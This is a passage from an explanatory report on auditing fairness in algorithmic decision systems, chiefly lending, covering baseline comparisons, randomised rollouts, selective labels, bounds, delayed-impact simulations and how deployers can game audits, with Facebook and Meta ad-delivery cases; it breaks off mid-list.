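The third baseline requires someone to work out what is feasible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the "frontier", the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any algorithm could achieve with the available data. A lender whose algorithm falls short of the frontier could narrow its fairness gap without making worse predictions. Feasible alternatives can also include changes other than a new algorithm. Narayanan cites work by Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending its prediction budget on helping more people.

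Even the best model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained for the hospital's care programme fell well short of their simulated ideal, so an organisation judged against the ideal could fail after doing everything possible. Comparing its outcomes with its own past results could let it pass after doing very little. Whoever sets the target should therefore specify the baseline before anyone sees the results.

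### Comparing the changes at two lenders

Last year's 11-point gap is a poor guide to what loan officers would have done this year, because incomes, interest rates and applicants may have changed. "Difference-in-differences" addresses this by using a similar organisation without the system to estimate the change that would have happened anyway. Suppose a second lender has the same number of applicants and kept its loan officers throughout:

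| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with the system: group A | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| Lender with the system: group B | 39% | 43% | +4 |
| **Its gap** | **11 points** | **9 points** | **−2** |
| Lender without it: group A | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lender without it: group B | 39% | 43% | +4 |
| **Its gap** | **11 points** | **7 points** | **−4** |

The estimated effect is the first lender's change minus the second's:

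(9 − 11) − (7 − 11) = −2 + 4 = 2.

The gap fell after deployment, yet the estimate is that the system left it 2 points wider than it would otherwise have been.

This estimate depends on the "parallel trends" assumption that, without the system, the first lender's gap would have changed by as many points as the second's. Nobody can test this directly, because the first lender did use the system. The auditor can check whether the two gaps moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still not proven.

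The assumption fails if something else changed at only one lender. Suppose the second lender ran a campaign to attract better-qualified applicants from group B, and the campaign accounts for 3 of its 4 points. The first lender's gap would then have narrowed by only 1 point anyway, so the system narrowed it by 1 point instead of widening it by 2.

The timing of the deployment can also bias the estimate. If the first lender bought the system after a year when its gap was unusually wide, the gap might have fallen by more than 4 points without the system, and the estimate would then understate how much the system widened it.

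The choice of scale matters when the lenders start with gaps of different sizes. If the second lender's gap had fallen from 22 points to 14, subtracting the changes in points would give an effect of −2 + 8 = 6 points. A proportional comparison would still give 2 points, because the second lender's gap would have shrunk by the same proportion as before, 4/11.

Even if trends are parallel, the estimate may reflect chance. The standard error of the lender's gap in one year is about 0.9 points. The estimate combines four such gaps, so its standard error is about twice that, roughly 1.75 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 5.4. A lender can therefore be sure that it has a gap without knowing whether its system widened or narrowed it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point effect, both lenders would need about six times as many applications.

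### Randomised rollouts and cut-offs

A randomised trial does not require the assumption of parallel trends. The lender randomly assigns half of each group's applications to the system and half to loan officers. The two halves then differ only by chance, so if the gap between groups under the system differs from the gap under loan officers by more than chance would explain, that difference is the system's effect.

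The lender must keep its old procedure running, let an outsider control the assignment, record which method decided each case, and prevent staff from moving favoured applicants between the halves. Randomisation removes the dependence on another lender but doesn't reduce the noise. Splitting a year's 20,000 applications in half still gives a standard error of about 1.75 points.

Keeping the result up to date is harder. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that researchers increasingly run such trials in medicine and criminal justice, but usually cannot run a new one every time a developer updates the model.

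If the lender wants every branch to have the system eventually, it can stagger the rollout across branches in a random order. The auditor then compares the branches that have the system with those still waiting. The lender must keep to the order, even if a manager asks to go first, and must report both groups' results over the same dates.

The comparison ends once the last branch has the system, so this design may miss effects that appear years later. Also, if the system's effect grows over time, using branches that already have it as the baseline for later ones can make a harmful effect look smaller, or even beneficial.

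An auditor can compare applicants just below and just above a cut-off without changing the rollout. Under the lender's 30% condition, an applicant at 29.9% can get a loan and one at 30.1% cannot. If the two are otherwise alike, a difference in their later debts comes from the loan. For this comparison, the lender must release the exact percentages and let the auditor trace both borrowers and refused applicants.

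This comparison fails if people can choose which side of the limit they fall on. Applicants who know the limit might ask for slightly smaller loans, and those just below 30% would then be better informed than those just above it. An unusually high number of applications at 29% would suggest that this is happening. Even when the comparison is valid, it measures the effect of a loan only on people near the limit. The auditor can compare that effect between groups, but it doesn't show how the whole system compares with loan officers.

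### Repayment is visible only for borrowers

Some outcomes do not exist for refused applicants, so an auditor cannot recover them by tracing those applicants. A lender, for example, can see whether a person repays only if it approves the loan. This is the "selective labels" problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem at child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a worker screens the case in for investigation.

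Checking a target such as equal approval rates among people who would repay requires these labels, while calculating an impact ratio does not. Suppose 95% of the lender's borrowers in each group repay. The table shows how the result depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody has observed.

| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Approval rate among A's repayers | Approval rate among B's repayers | Result |
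|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 77% | 70% | A ahead by 7 points |
| 30% in A, 60% in B | 77% | 54% | A ahead by 23 points |
| 60% in A, 30% in B | 63% | 70% | B ahead by 7 points |

Using only observed repayments would not help, since the lender approved everyone whose repayment it can see. Both groups would score 100%.

A common remedy, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines, is to train a model on borrowers and use it to predict what refused applicants would have done if given loans. The predictions go wrong if refused applicants differ from borrowers in ways the records do not show. For example, if loan officers turned away people who seemed evasive in interviews, a model trained on borrowers with similar incomes would overestimate how likely those people were to repay.

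The lender could instead approve a random sample of the people its rule would refuse. With 400 such loans in each group, the auditor could estimate each group's repayment rate to within about 5 percentage points. But if only 40% repaid, 480 of the 800 loans would default, harming the borrowers as well as the lender. A rule check would also count each loan as a violation unless the lender's rule allowed for these random approvals.

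### When one decision affects other people

The notation *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) assumes that a person's outcome depends only on how the organisation treats that person. Many decisions have spillovers that violate this assumption. In a care programme with 100 places, admitting one patient keeps another out. Narayanan notes that vaccinating a person benefits others, and that imprisoning a person can harm others, such as the prisoner's community.

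Spillovers can also bias the comparison between two lenders. If the first lender's system refuses more low-income applicants from group B, some of them will apply to the second lender and widen its gap. The auditor would mistake the wider gap for a change that was happening anyway and underestimate the system's harm.

One solution is to randomise whole towns or branches, so that most spillovers stay within one half of the trial. The deployer must then give up control over where the system operates, and the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose the lender randomises 50 branches with 400 applications each, and the outcomes of applicants at the same branch have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 399 × 0.01, or about 5, so 20,000 applications give an estimate about as precise as 4,000 independent ones would.

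### Bounds when the effect cannot be pinned down

If no design supplies a single baseline figure, an auditor can still calculate the highest and lowest values the evidence allows, but without any assumptions this range is often too wide to be useful. The lender knows that 1,634 of group B's 4,000 applicants repaid, but not how many of the 2,280 it refused would have. The share who would repay could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the refused applicants would, to 98%, if all of them would.

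Zhang and colleagues narrow such bounds for a common problem: an organisation has tested one model in a randomised trial and wants to know what would happen with a newer one. They run the new model on the old trial's cases and see where its predictions are correct. They make four main assumptions:

1. A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one for the same person.
2. People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help at least as much and its incorrect ones harm at least as much.
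3. For one "neutral" prediction, such as raising no alert, the model's accuracy makes no difference. The method works without this assumption but may give wider bounds.
4. The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

The method also requires that predictions do not change the correct answer, and it works best when researchers know that answer for everyone in the trial.

A small example shows how the bounds work. A court has never used alerts and considers a model that warns judges about defendants likely to miss a hearing. Outcomes run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and past records cover 100 defendants:

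- The model raises no alert for 60, whose average outcome was 0.75. By the third assumption, this stays the same.
- It raises 25 correct alerts. The average outcome was 0.5 without them, so with them it lies between 0.5 and 1.
- It raises 15 false alerts. The average outcome was 0.9 without them, so with them it lies between 0 and 0.9.

The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.575. The upper bound is 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.135 = 0.835. Without the first assumption, the outcomes after an alert could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bounds would be 0.45 and 0.85.

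Zhang and colleagues tested the method on records from an experiment that showed judges risk scores from 1 to 6 before bail decisions. They simulated how judges and defendants would respond to alerts, so they knew the true answer. They scored each case higher if the defendant appeared in court and subtracted a small penalty if the judge required bail. They compared their bounds with those from a 2025 method by Chen and Oberst, which does not use whether individual predictions were correct.

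| Model under evaluation | Width, earlier method | Width, new method | New bounds | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent alerts, after a trial | 0.704 | 0.331 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 |
| New risk score, after a trial | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 |
| Alerts for scores above 3, no trial | 0.281 | 0.140 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 |
| Alerts for scores above 1, no trial | 0.802 | 0.454 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 |
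| Alerts for scores above 3, no trial, some correct answers hidden | 0.281 | 0.204 | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.697 |

The bounds contained the true value every time and were always narrower than those of the earlier method. They were widest when the new model raised many alerts, because the old records hold little evidence about what follows an alert.

The simulated judges trusted a more precise model more, as the second assumption requires, so the results don't show that real judges would. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the simulation is realistic, but they provide tests that can disprove the assumptions. For instance, the first assumption is false if two models in a trial disagreed and people did worse on average under the correct one. Passing such a test doesn't prove an assumption, because some people can be harmed even when the average outcome is no worse.

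The method has two drawbacks for the lender. First, it suits tasks like diagnosis, where doctors can often establish the right answer later, but the lender has no repayment data for anyone it refused. Second, the bounds are wide compared with the effects at issue. If the bounds on each group's average were 0.12 apart, the bounds on the gap between groups would be 0.24 apart, too wide for an auditor to detect a 2-point change.

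Even this much requires the deployer to keep the trial's records and let the auditor run each new model on them. If there was no trial, the deployer must supply records from before any system was in use.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also use bounds, but to estimate how a COMPAS score would change if the defendant's race, age or sex were different. They found that changing age from young to old directly lowered the score. For race, they found that a "spurious" effect, one that comes through common causes such as birthplace, raised scores for African-American defendants. These results do not show what would happen to defendants if courts stopped using COMPAS.

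### Is the gap the right outcome to compare?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that researchers and campaigners have focused too much on gaps between groups. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he says, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, or use a score they can hardly challenge.

He gives several reasons why relative disparity became the dominant concern. Computer scientists could turn it into a clean mathematical problem, and lawyers could apply existing discrimination law. Journalists found that readers immediately recognised discrimination as wrong. Advocates could present redistribution as a technical correction, which seemed to avoid a political fight. Companies preferred adjusting a model to reforming their institutions.

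Hiring tools are Narayanan's main example of what this approach misses. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score. A tool like that could have an impact ratio of 1 and still waste every applicant's time by scoring them on things unrelated to the job.

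He also argues that a model's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, releases increased similarly for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. An auditor could have found this by comparing releases before and after the change, but not by examining only the scores. The example is therefore a stronger argument against auditing the model alone than against measuring gaps.

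Narayanan himself co-wrote the best defence of group comparison. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that discrimination is especially serious when it systematically disadvantages a social group. It would be arbitrary for one employer to reject left-handed people, but if banks, schools and landlords did so too, handedness would determine a person's place in society. An auditor can detect such a pattern only by comparing groups. Comparisons can also reveal that an organisation is deliberately using proxies, or that decisions add to an earlier injustice.

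*Social groups and normative individualism* similarly observes that social injustices usually affect identifiable groups through their lasting relations with other groups and institutions. On this view, a gap in outcomes matters because it affects a group's position, even if every individual decision has a defensible reason.

The defence does not require treating every gap as unjust. *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes measures that constitute unfairness from those that merely suggest it. It cites Hellman, who holds that differences between groups in the balance of errors only suggest unfairness, because they can also result from different underlying rates. Narayanan, too, accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics but not as constraints a system must satisfy.

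Compared with the second lender, the system raised group A's approval rate by 2 points, or 320 loans, and left group B's unchanged. Group B lost no approvals but fell further behind group A. Someone concerned with relative position would count this as a harm, especially if loans help people get ahead in housing or business, but someone concerned only with how each group fares in absolute terms would not.

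Conversely, the lender could eliminate its gap by cutting group A's approval rate to 43%. This would deny loans to 1,440 people without helping anyone in group B. Reporting the gap alone would make this look like a complete success, so an auditor should also report how each group's rate changed from its own baseline.

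## How long must outcomes be followed?

The lender can compare each group's approval rate with its baseline as soon as the year ends. Repayment problems take longer to appear because a borrower approved in March may not miss a payment until the following year. The lender's five-year over-indebtedness target allows for this delay, but five years is also long enough for the economy to change and the lender to replace its system several times.

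### Delayed impact and feedback

The delayed impact of a decision is its later effect on a person's life. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives the example of a borrower's savings rate or debt-to-income ratio two years after a lending decision.

A delayed impact can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change people's circumstances and so change its later decisions. Suppose the lender approves a three-year loan in 2026 and the borrower defaults in 2029. The lender's rule excludes anyone with a default in the past 24 months, so it must refuse that person until 2031. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing loops, which keep pushing a system in the same direction, from balancing loops, which stabilise it. The lender's loop would be reinforcing if refusal drove people to more expensive credit and they defaulted again.

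### When a loan helps the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of such a loop. In their main test, a credit score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 if the borrower defaults. For somebody with a chance *ρ* of repaying, the expected change is

75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*) = 225*ρ* − 150.

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when *ρ*, the chance of repaying, is 150/225, or two thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. A refused applicant's score stays the same.

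The change in a group's average score is then

Δ*μ* = Σ *π*(*x*) *τ*(*x*) Δ(*x*),

where *π*(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, *τ*(*x*) is the share of those people whom the bank approves, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change for a borrower with that score.

The table applies this to a hypothetical group B of 100 people in five equal bands. The lender approves the safest band first and works down.

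| Chance of repaying | Expected change per borrower | Group's approval rate if the lender stops here | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 40% | −60.0 | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | −82.5 | 80% | −16.5 |
| 20% | −105.0 | 100% | −37.5 |

Suppose the lender must approve both groups at the same rate. Group B's average score rises by 12 points if that rate is 40%, stays the same if it is 60%, and falls by 16.5 points if it is 80%. The impact ratio is 1 in all three cases. Individual scores still change a lot at the 60% rate, where the 20 safest borrowers gain 52.5 points each on average and the 20 riskiest lose 60.

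A lender that cares only about profit would usually approve fewer applicants than would benefit from a loan. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so it would approve only the top band. A requirement that raised group B's approval rate from 20% to 40% would help the group at the lender's expense. Liu and colleagues prove that profit-seeking never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Requiring equal approval rates can lower it, especially if the protected group is small, because the shared rate then stays close to the one that suits the larger group.

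The researchers also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equalising approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average in either case, although the theory shows that it can in others.

The scores and repayment rates came from real records, but the researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points, so this is a simulation. If a default lowered the borrower's score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and approving 80% of the hypothetical group would raise its average score by 9 points instead of lowering it by 16.5. Liu and colleagues also show that equal approval rates are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating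 the protected group's ability to repay.

### Longer simulations

A one-step model leaves out what happens when people apply again. D'Amour and colleagues simulated longer runs in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). According to She and colleagues, this work showed that analysing a system at one moment is not enough to find unfairness that develops over time.

She and colleagues took their lending models from that study and built a tool, FairSense, to find out which assumptions matter most. A developer gives it the design options for a system, a measure of fairness and a model of how decisions change the population. The tool runs each combination of settings many times with random variation, then uses regression to estimate how much each setting affects the result. The researchers tried it on three systems:

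| Simulated system | Gap measured | Average change over the run | Most influential setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approval rates of White and Black applicants | Up by 3.2% | Lending policy (77% of the variation) |
| Opioid risk scores | Average scores of men and women | From 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of prediction model (97%) |
| Predictive policing | Police attention across districts | From 0.74% to 21.5% | Share of crimes discovered outside predicted hotspots (69%) |

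In the policing simulation's reinforcing loop, the model sends police to places with many recorded crimes, where police discover more crimes, and the new records make the model send them back. The gap grew by less when police discovered more of the crimes elsewhere.

The lending simulation compared a policy that maximised the bank's profit with one that equalised approval rates among people who would repay, across 768 combinations of settings. The gap in overall approval rates grew less under the profit-maximising policy. The assumed size of the score drop after a default explained only about 1.4% of the variation, but the simulation covered only drops of 16 to 40 points, far smaller than the 150 points Liu and colleagues used.

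She and colleagues say that they did not check their simulations against the real world. Doing so properly would mean running every version of a system, including the harmful ones, on real people. Instead, they compared their results with earlier models and found that the lending result agreed with Liu and colleagues' theory. But both studies used the same credit data and assumed that a default lowers a person's score, so their agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers.

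Simulated gaps can also change direction during a run. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), two groups' chances of getting and repaying a loan were far apart for the first 20 steps but eventually settled close together. An auditor who stopped at step 20 would have reported a large gap that later almost disappeared. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes the opposite risk. In its simplest model, the groups are equal on average over the long run, but chance alone drives them apart for a time. The paper concludes that gaps can return after the groups reach parity, so finding parity at the end of year five would not show that it will last.

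### When people stop applying

Researchers call a system "performative" if using it changes the population it makes decisions about. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which loan decisions also change people's willingness to apply. At each step, some people request loans and a learned policy approves or refuses each request. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and everyone's chance of applying again depends partly on past approvals. A group that keeps getting refused gradually stops applying.

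Policies trained to equalise approval rates among creditworthy applicants met that goal early and then behaved much like profit-maximising policies. Under these policies, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A policy trained to narrow the wealth gap lent to nearly everyone and closed the gap, while earning about two thirds of the maximum profit.

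These results come entirely from a simulation, and one of its assumptions favours generous lending. In the simulation, a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can help a borrower but never harm them. If defaults harmed borrowers as much as Liu and colleagues assumed, lending to nearly everyone could leave some borrowers worse off.

The discouragement effect could still mislead an auditor who looks only at approval rates. Suppose repeated refusals persuade half of the lender's 1,800 lower-income applicants from group B to stop applying. Of the 3,100 group B applicants who remain, the lender approves 1,540 with higher incomes and 90 with lower incomes. Group B's approval rate rises from 43% to 53%, slightly above group A's, even though 90 fewer people in the group receive loans. To notice this, the auditor has to track the number of applicants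 as well as the share approved.

### Can fairer lending also help the lender?

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked whether a fairer policy that looks costly today can turn out better for the lender as well. In their model, the lender chooses a credit-score cut-off for each group by weighing its own losses against fairness. After one round of loans, scores change and the lender applies the same cut-offs to the same people again. One policy beats another if, in the second round, it does at least as well on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on at least one of them.

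They proved that, under certain conditions, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice. The main condition is that an applicant at the lender's break-even point will, on average, be cheaper to serve next time if they are given the loan than if they are refused. The lender loses almost nothing on such a loan at first, and gains a better customer if the borrower repays. The result also assumes that fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group without reducing the other group's approvals.

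The researchers tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the 2003 credit scores. The lender's preferred cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. If a repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, every cut-off between about 620 and 655 was worse than some lower one. The range extended down to about 580 for a gain of 75 points and about 550 for a gain of 150. The best policy therefore depended heavily on how much a repayment raised scores, which nobody had measured.

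It also depended on the definition of fairness. When the goal was to equalise refusal rates instead, the policy raised the cut-off for White applicants from about 600 to 700. With a gain of 75 points, the lender's second-round losses were then lowest if it gave fairness no weight.

This is compatible with the harm that Liu and colleagues found. In the main tests by Valdrighi and colleagues, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender broke even at a repayment chance of 83%. If borrowers gain 75 points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting, those with a repayment chance between 67% and 83% gain points on average, but a lender that considers only the current round refuses them. A modest fairness requirement can help these borrowers, while a stronger one can lead the lender to approve people whom the loans would harm.

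### What the four simulations assume

The four lending studies differ in what they assume a decision does to a person:

| Study | After repayment | After default | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises by 75 | Score falls by 150 | No change |
| She and colleagues | Score rises by 8 to 20 | Score falls by 16 to 40 | Random change, drawn separately from approvals |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises by a share of the loan | No change | No change in wealth, but people may apply less |
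| Valdrighi and colleagues, main tests | Score rises by 37.5 to 150 | Score falls by 150 | Score falls by 50 |

The last column can matter as much as the others. If refusal lowers a score by 50 points, a loan leaves the applicant with a higher expected score than a refusal when 225*ρ* − 150 is greater than −50, which requires a repayment chance above 44%. If refusal leaves the score unchanged, as Liu and colleagues assume, the chance must be above 67%.

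None of these four studies followed real borrowers to see how a lending policy changed their finances. Palit and colleagues explain that such evidence is hard to get because ordinary credit datasets record what happened under a single approval rule and do not show how people would have responded to another. Experimenting on real applicants could also mean using rules researchers expect to do harm.

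*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that one-off checks do not adequately capture unfairness over long periods. Simulations show how a one-off check can fail, but they cannot be used to determine how many years a lender should wait, since a "step" in a model has no fixed length. They are more useful for deciding what to measure. The lender should record how repayment and default affect borrowers, what happens to refused applicants, and who stops applying. Some researchers suggest using data from the running system in this way to correct the model.

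### Choosing a period

The lender can work out a minimum follow-up period from the length of its loans and its rule. A borrower who takes a three-year loan in 2026 can default as late as 2029, and the 24-month condition then excludes them until 2031. Following that borrower for less than five years would miss part of the exclusion.

The longer outcomes are followed, the more they can be affected by outside causes, such as changes in rents, wages and interest rates. Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to one round of lending decisions partly because economic changes might outweigh the effect of those decisions over longer periods.

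Suppose the lender's system widens the over-indebtedness gap by 0.4 percentage points a year for five years and then has no further effect. Other causes move the gap up or down by about 1 point in a typical year. If these yearly movements are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of time:

| Years of follow-up | Effect of the system | Typical movement from other causes | Effect ÷ other movement |
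|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | 0.63 |

In this example, the best time to measure the gap is when the system's effect is complete, because measuring earlier misses part of the effect and waiting longer only adds noise. Even at five years, other causes typically change the gap more than the system does, so the lender still needs a comparison, such as a similar lender or a randomised trial.

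The lender also loses track of applicants over time. If 10% of those remaining become untraceable each year, it will have results for 59% of the original applicants after five years, or about 2,360 of group B's 4,000. If people in serious debt are harder to trace, the results will overstate how well applicants are doing.

Meanwhile, the lender keeps changing its system. If it installs a new version every January, it will be using its sixth version when the five-year results for 2026 arrive in 2031. Those results may not apply to the sixth version. They also may not isolate the effect of the 2026 version, because some applicants will have reapplied and received decisions from later versions.

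The lender can reduce this problem by following each year's applicants and reporting their results after one, two and five years. In 2031, it would have five-year results for people who applied in 2026, two-year results for 2029 and one-year results for 2030. The one-year and two-year results help only if they are a good guide to long-term results.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is a measurement that an auditor uses in place of an outcome that takes longer to appear. The lender might count missed payments in the first six months instead of waiting five years to measure over-indebtedness. Credit scores often serve the same purpose. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that Liu and colleagues used the score as a proxy for financial well-being.

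An early indicator can predict individuals' late outcomes well and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a system. Relying on it is safe only if the system affects the late outcome solely through the indicator and if people with the same indicator value have the same late outcomes, on average, whichever system made the decision.

Suppose that under the old procedure, 10% of borrowers miss an early payment. Five years later, 60% of those borrowers are over-indebted, compared with 10% of the rest, so the overall rate is 15%. A new system reduces early missed payments to 6%. If the 60% and 10% rates still held, overall over-indebtedness would fall to 13% (0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 10%).

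But the new system reduced missed payments by offering longer loans with smaller instalments. Borrowers now owe more in total and stay in debt longer. Among those who make their early payments, 14% are over-indebted after five years instead of 10%. The overall rate is then 0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 14%, or 16.8%, which is a rise of almost two points instead of the two-point fall predicted from the indicator.

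In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, credit scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. Lending to more Black applicants lowered their average chance of repaying in the next round, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate. Accuracy rose because borrowers who had defaulted had such low scores that the lender could correctly refuse them. An auditor who used accuracy as an early sign of success would have mistaken the harm for progress. A measure based only on gains and losses from approved loans did not improve.

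Similarly, a count of wrongly refused applicants can fall because being refused made some of them less able to repay, so they no longer count as people the lender should have approved.

The lender can test an indicator on past applicants whose five-year results it already has. It needs early and late results from several past changes in its lending, to see whether the changes that improved the indicator also improved the outcome. A correlation between early missed payments and later debt would not be enough, because that correlation also held under the old procedure in the example. Few lenders are likely to have many past changes to compare.

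A lender can also use the later outcomes of an existing system's decisions to choose the next system. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* proposes a method, ELF, that requires the lender to collect those outcomes but does not need a formula linking them to decisions. If outcomes take two years to observe, a model trained in 2026 would have to learn from decisions made in 2024 or earlier.

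### Checking a rule on the day

An auditor can finish a rule check as soon as the lender makes a decision, and a later default would not change the result. The lender can then correct a wrongful refusal while the applicant still needs the money, whereas a five-year study of outcomes may help only later applicants.

The check is fast because it doesn't measure consequences. If the person who defaulted in 2029 applies again in 2030 and the lender refuses, the refusal will also pass the check. The lender could pass every rule check for five years while its loans steadily lowered group B's average credit score.

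A regulator could try to turn research on delayed effects into a decision rule, such as a ban on loans to people whose predicted chance of repaying is below two thirds. An auditor could check compliance on the day a loan is made. But the two-thirds figure comes from assumed changes in credit scores, and it falls to 44% if refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. Somebody would still have to follow borrowers and refused applicants for years to find the right limit.

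## Which check is easier to game?

A lender that wanted to keep making risky loans would have reason to look for ways around such a ban. Gaming means improving an audited measure without improving what the auditor wants to know about. A deployer (an organisation that runs a decision system) can do this deliberately, but it can also happen when staff are just trying to pass the audit.

If an auditor checks rule compliance by sampling at random from a complete log that the lender can no longer change, even a dishonest lender can lower the chance that the auditor finds a violation only by breaking its rule less often. But the lender can still choose the rule and influence the facts that go into each record.

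### Obeying the letter of a rule

Lenders usually write their own lending rules, and they can test several versions on past applications before choosing one. Suppose ten versions would earn about the same profit, but group B's approval rate ranges from 38% to 46% across them. The lender can adopt the version that approves 38% of group B and pass every rule check. It could also adopt a rule so vague that hardly any decision could break it, such as "refuse any applicant whose file raises concerns".

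Officers can also game the record. Suppose an applicant earns 2,700 a month in basic pay and 300 in regular overtime, and the repayments would be 840. If the loan officer verifies the overtime, repayments are 28% of verified income and the applicant gets the loan. If the officer verifies only the basic pay, repayments are 31% and the applicant doesn't. Both decisions obey the 30% condition. If officers asked applicants in group A for proof of overtime more often than those in group B, every file would still pass. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare how often officers verify overtime in each group, which is a population statistic.

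A company can also follow a rule faithfully and change very little. In 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit over discriminatory housing ads. One of its tools took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users like them. Facebook agreed that the tool would no longer consider age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields when it was used for housing, credit and employment ads.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the old and new versions by giving both the same lists and running the same ads. When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old version and 91.2% through the new one. When everyone on the list was a man, men made up over 99% with the old version and over 95% with the new one. The remaining data about users' behaviour still contained a lot of information about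 gender.

Sapiezynski and colleagues say they do not believe that Facebook broke the settlement or built the new version of the tool incorrectly. An auditor checking the tool's inputs would therefore have had nothing to report. The experiment measured who saw the ads. Facebook's ad delivery system also influences this, but it affected both versions.

### Three ways to raise an impact ratio

Suppose the lender is just below the four-fifths benchmark, as in the earlier case where it approved 1,648 people from group B and had an impact ratio of 0.79. Any of these changes would raise the ratio to 0.80:

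| Change | Group A approvals | Group B approvals | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 16 more people from group B | 8,320 of 16,000 | 1,664 of 4,000 | 16 more people get loans |
| Refuse 80 more people from group A | 8,240 of 16,000 | 1,648 of 4,000 | 80 fewer people get loans |
| Leave 39 of group B's refusals out of the count | 8,320 of 16,000 | 1,648 of 3,961 | None |

The 39 refusals are less than 1% of group B's applications. The lender could record them as withdrawals, postpone them until the next reporting year, or turn those people away at an enquiry stage before the count begins. An auditor who saw only the ratio could not tell which of these the lender had done.

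If the 30% condition were still in force, a rule check would flag the 16 extra approvals and the 80 extra refusals because they would all break the condition. The check would miss the 39 uncounted refusals unless the auditor also confirmed that each recorded withdrawal came from the applicant.

A deployer can also choose which records the auditor sees, or withhold an unfavourable audit if nobody requires it to publish. Taking a random sample from the complete log prevents the deployer from choosing the records but not from withholding the audit.

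### Meta's target for housing ads

Facebook, now called Meta, later had to meet an outcome target for the same kind of ad. To settle a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice in 2022, it agreed to make the audience that saw each housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to stop using the audience tool, according to Claims Journal (2022).

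The agreed measure, variance, is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual audience. Both are shares of impressions, the number of times users saw an ad. If men should account for 50% of impressions but account for 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing ads and by estimated race for 81.0%.

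Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, identify three ways to meet these terms without giving more people access to housing ads:

- Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women would then have equal numbers of impressions.
- It could leave the largest ads unbalanced, because every ad counts equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions.
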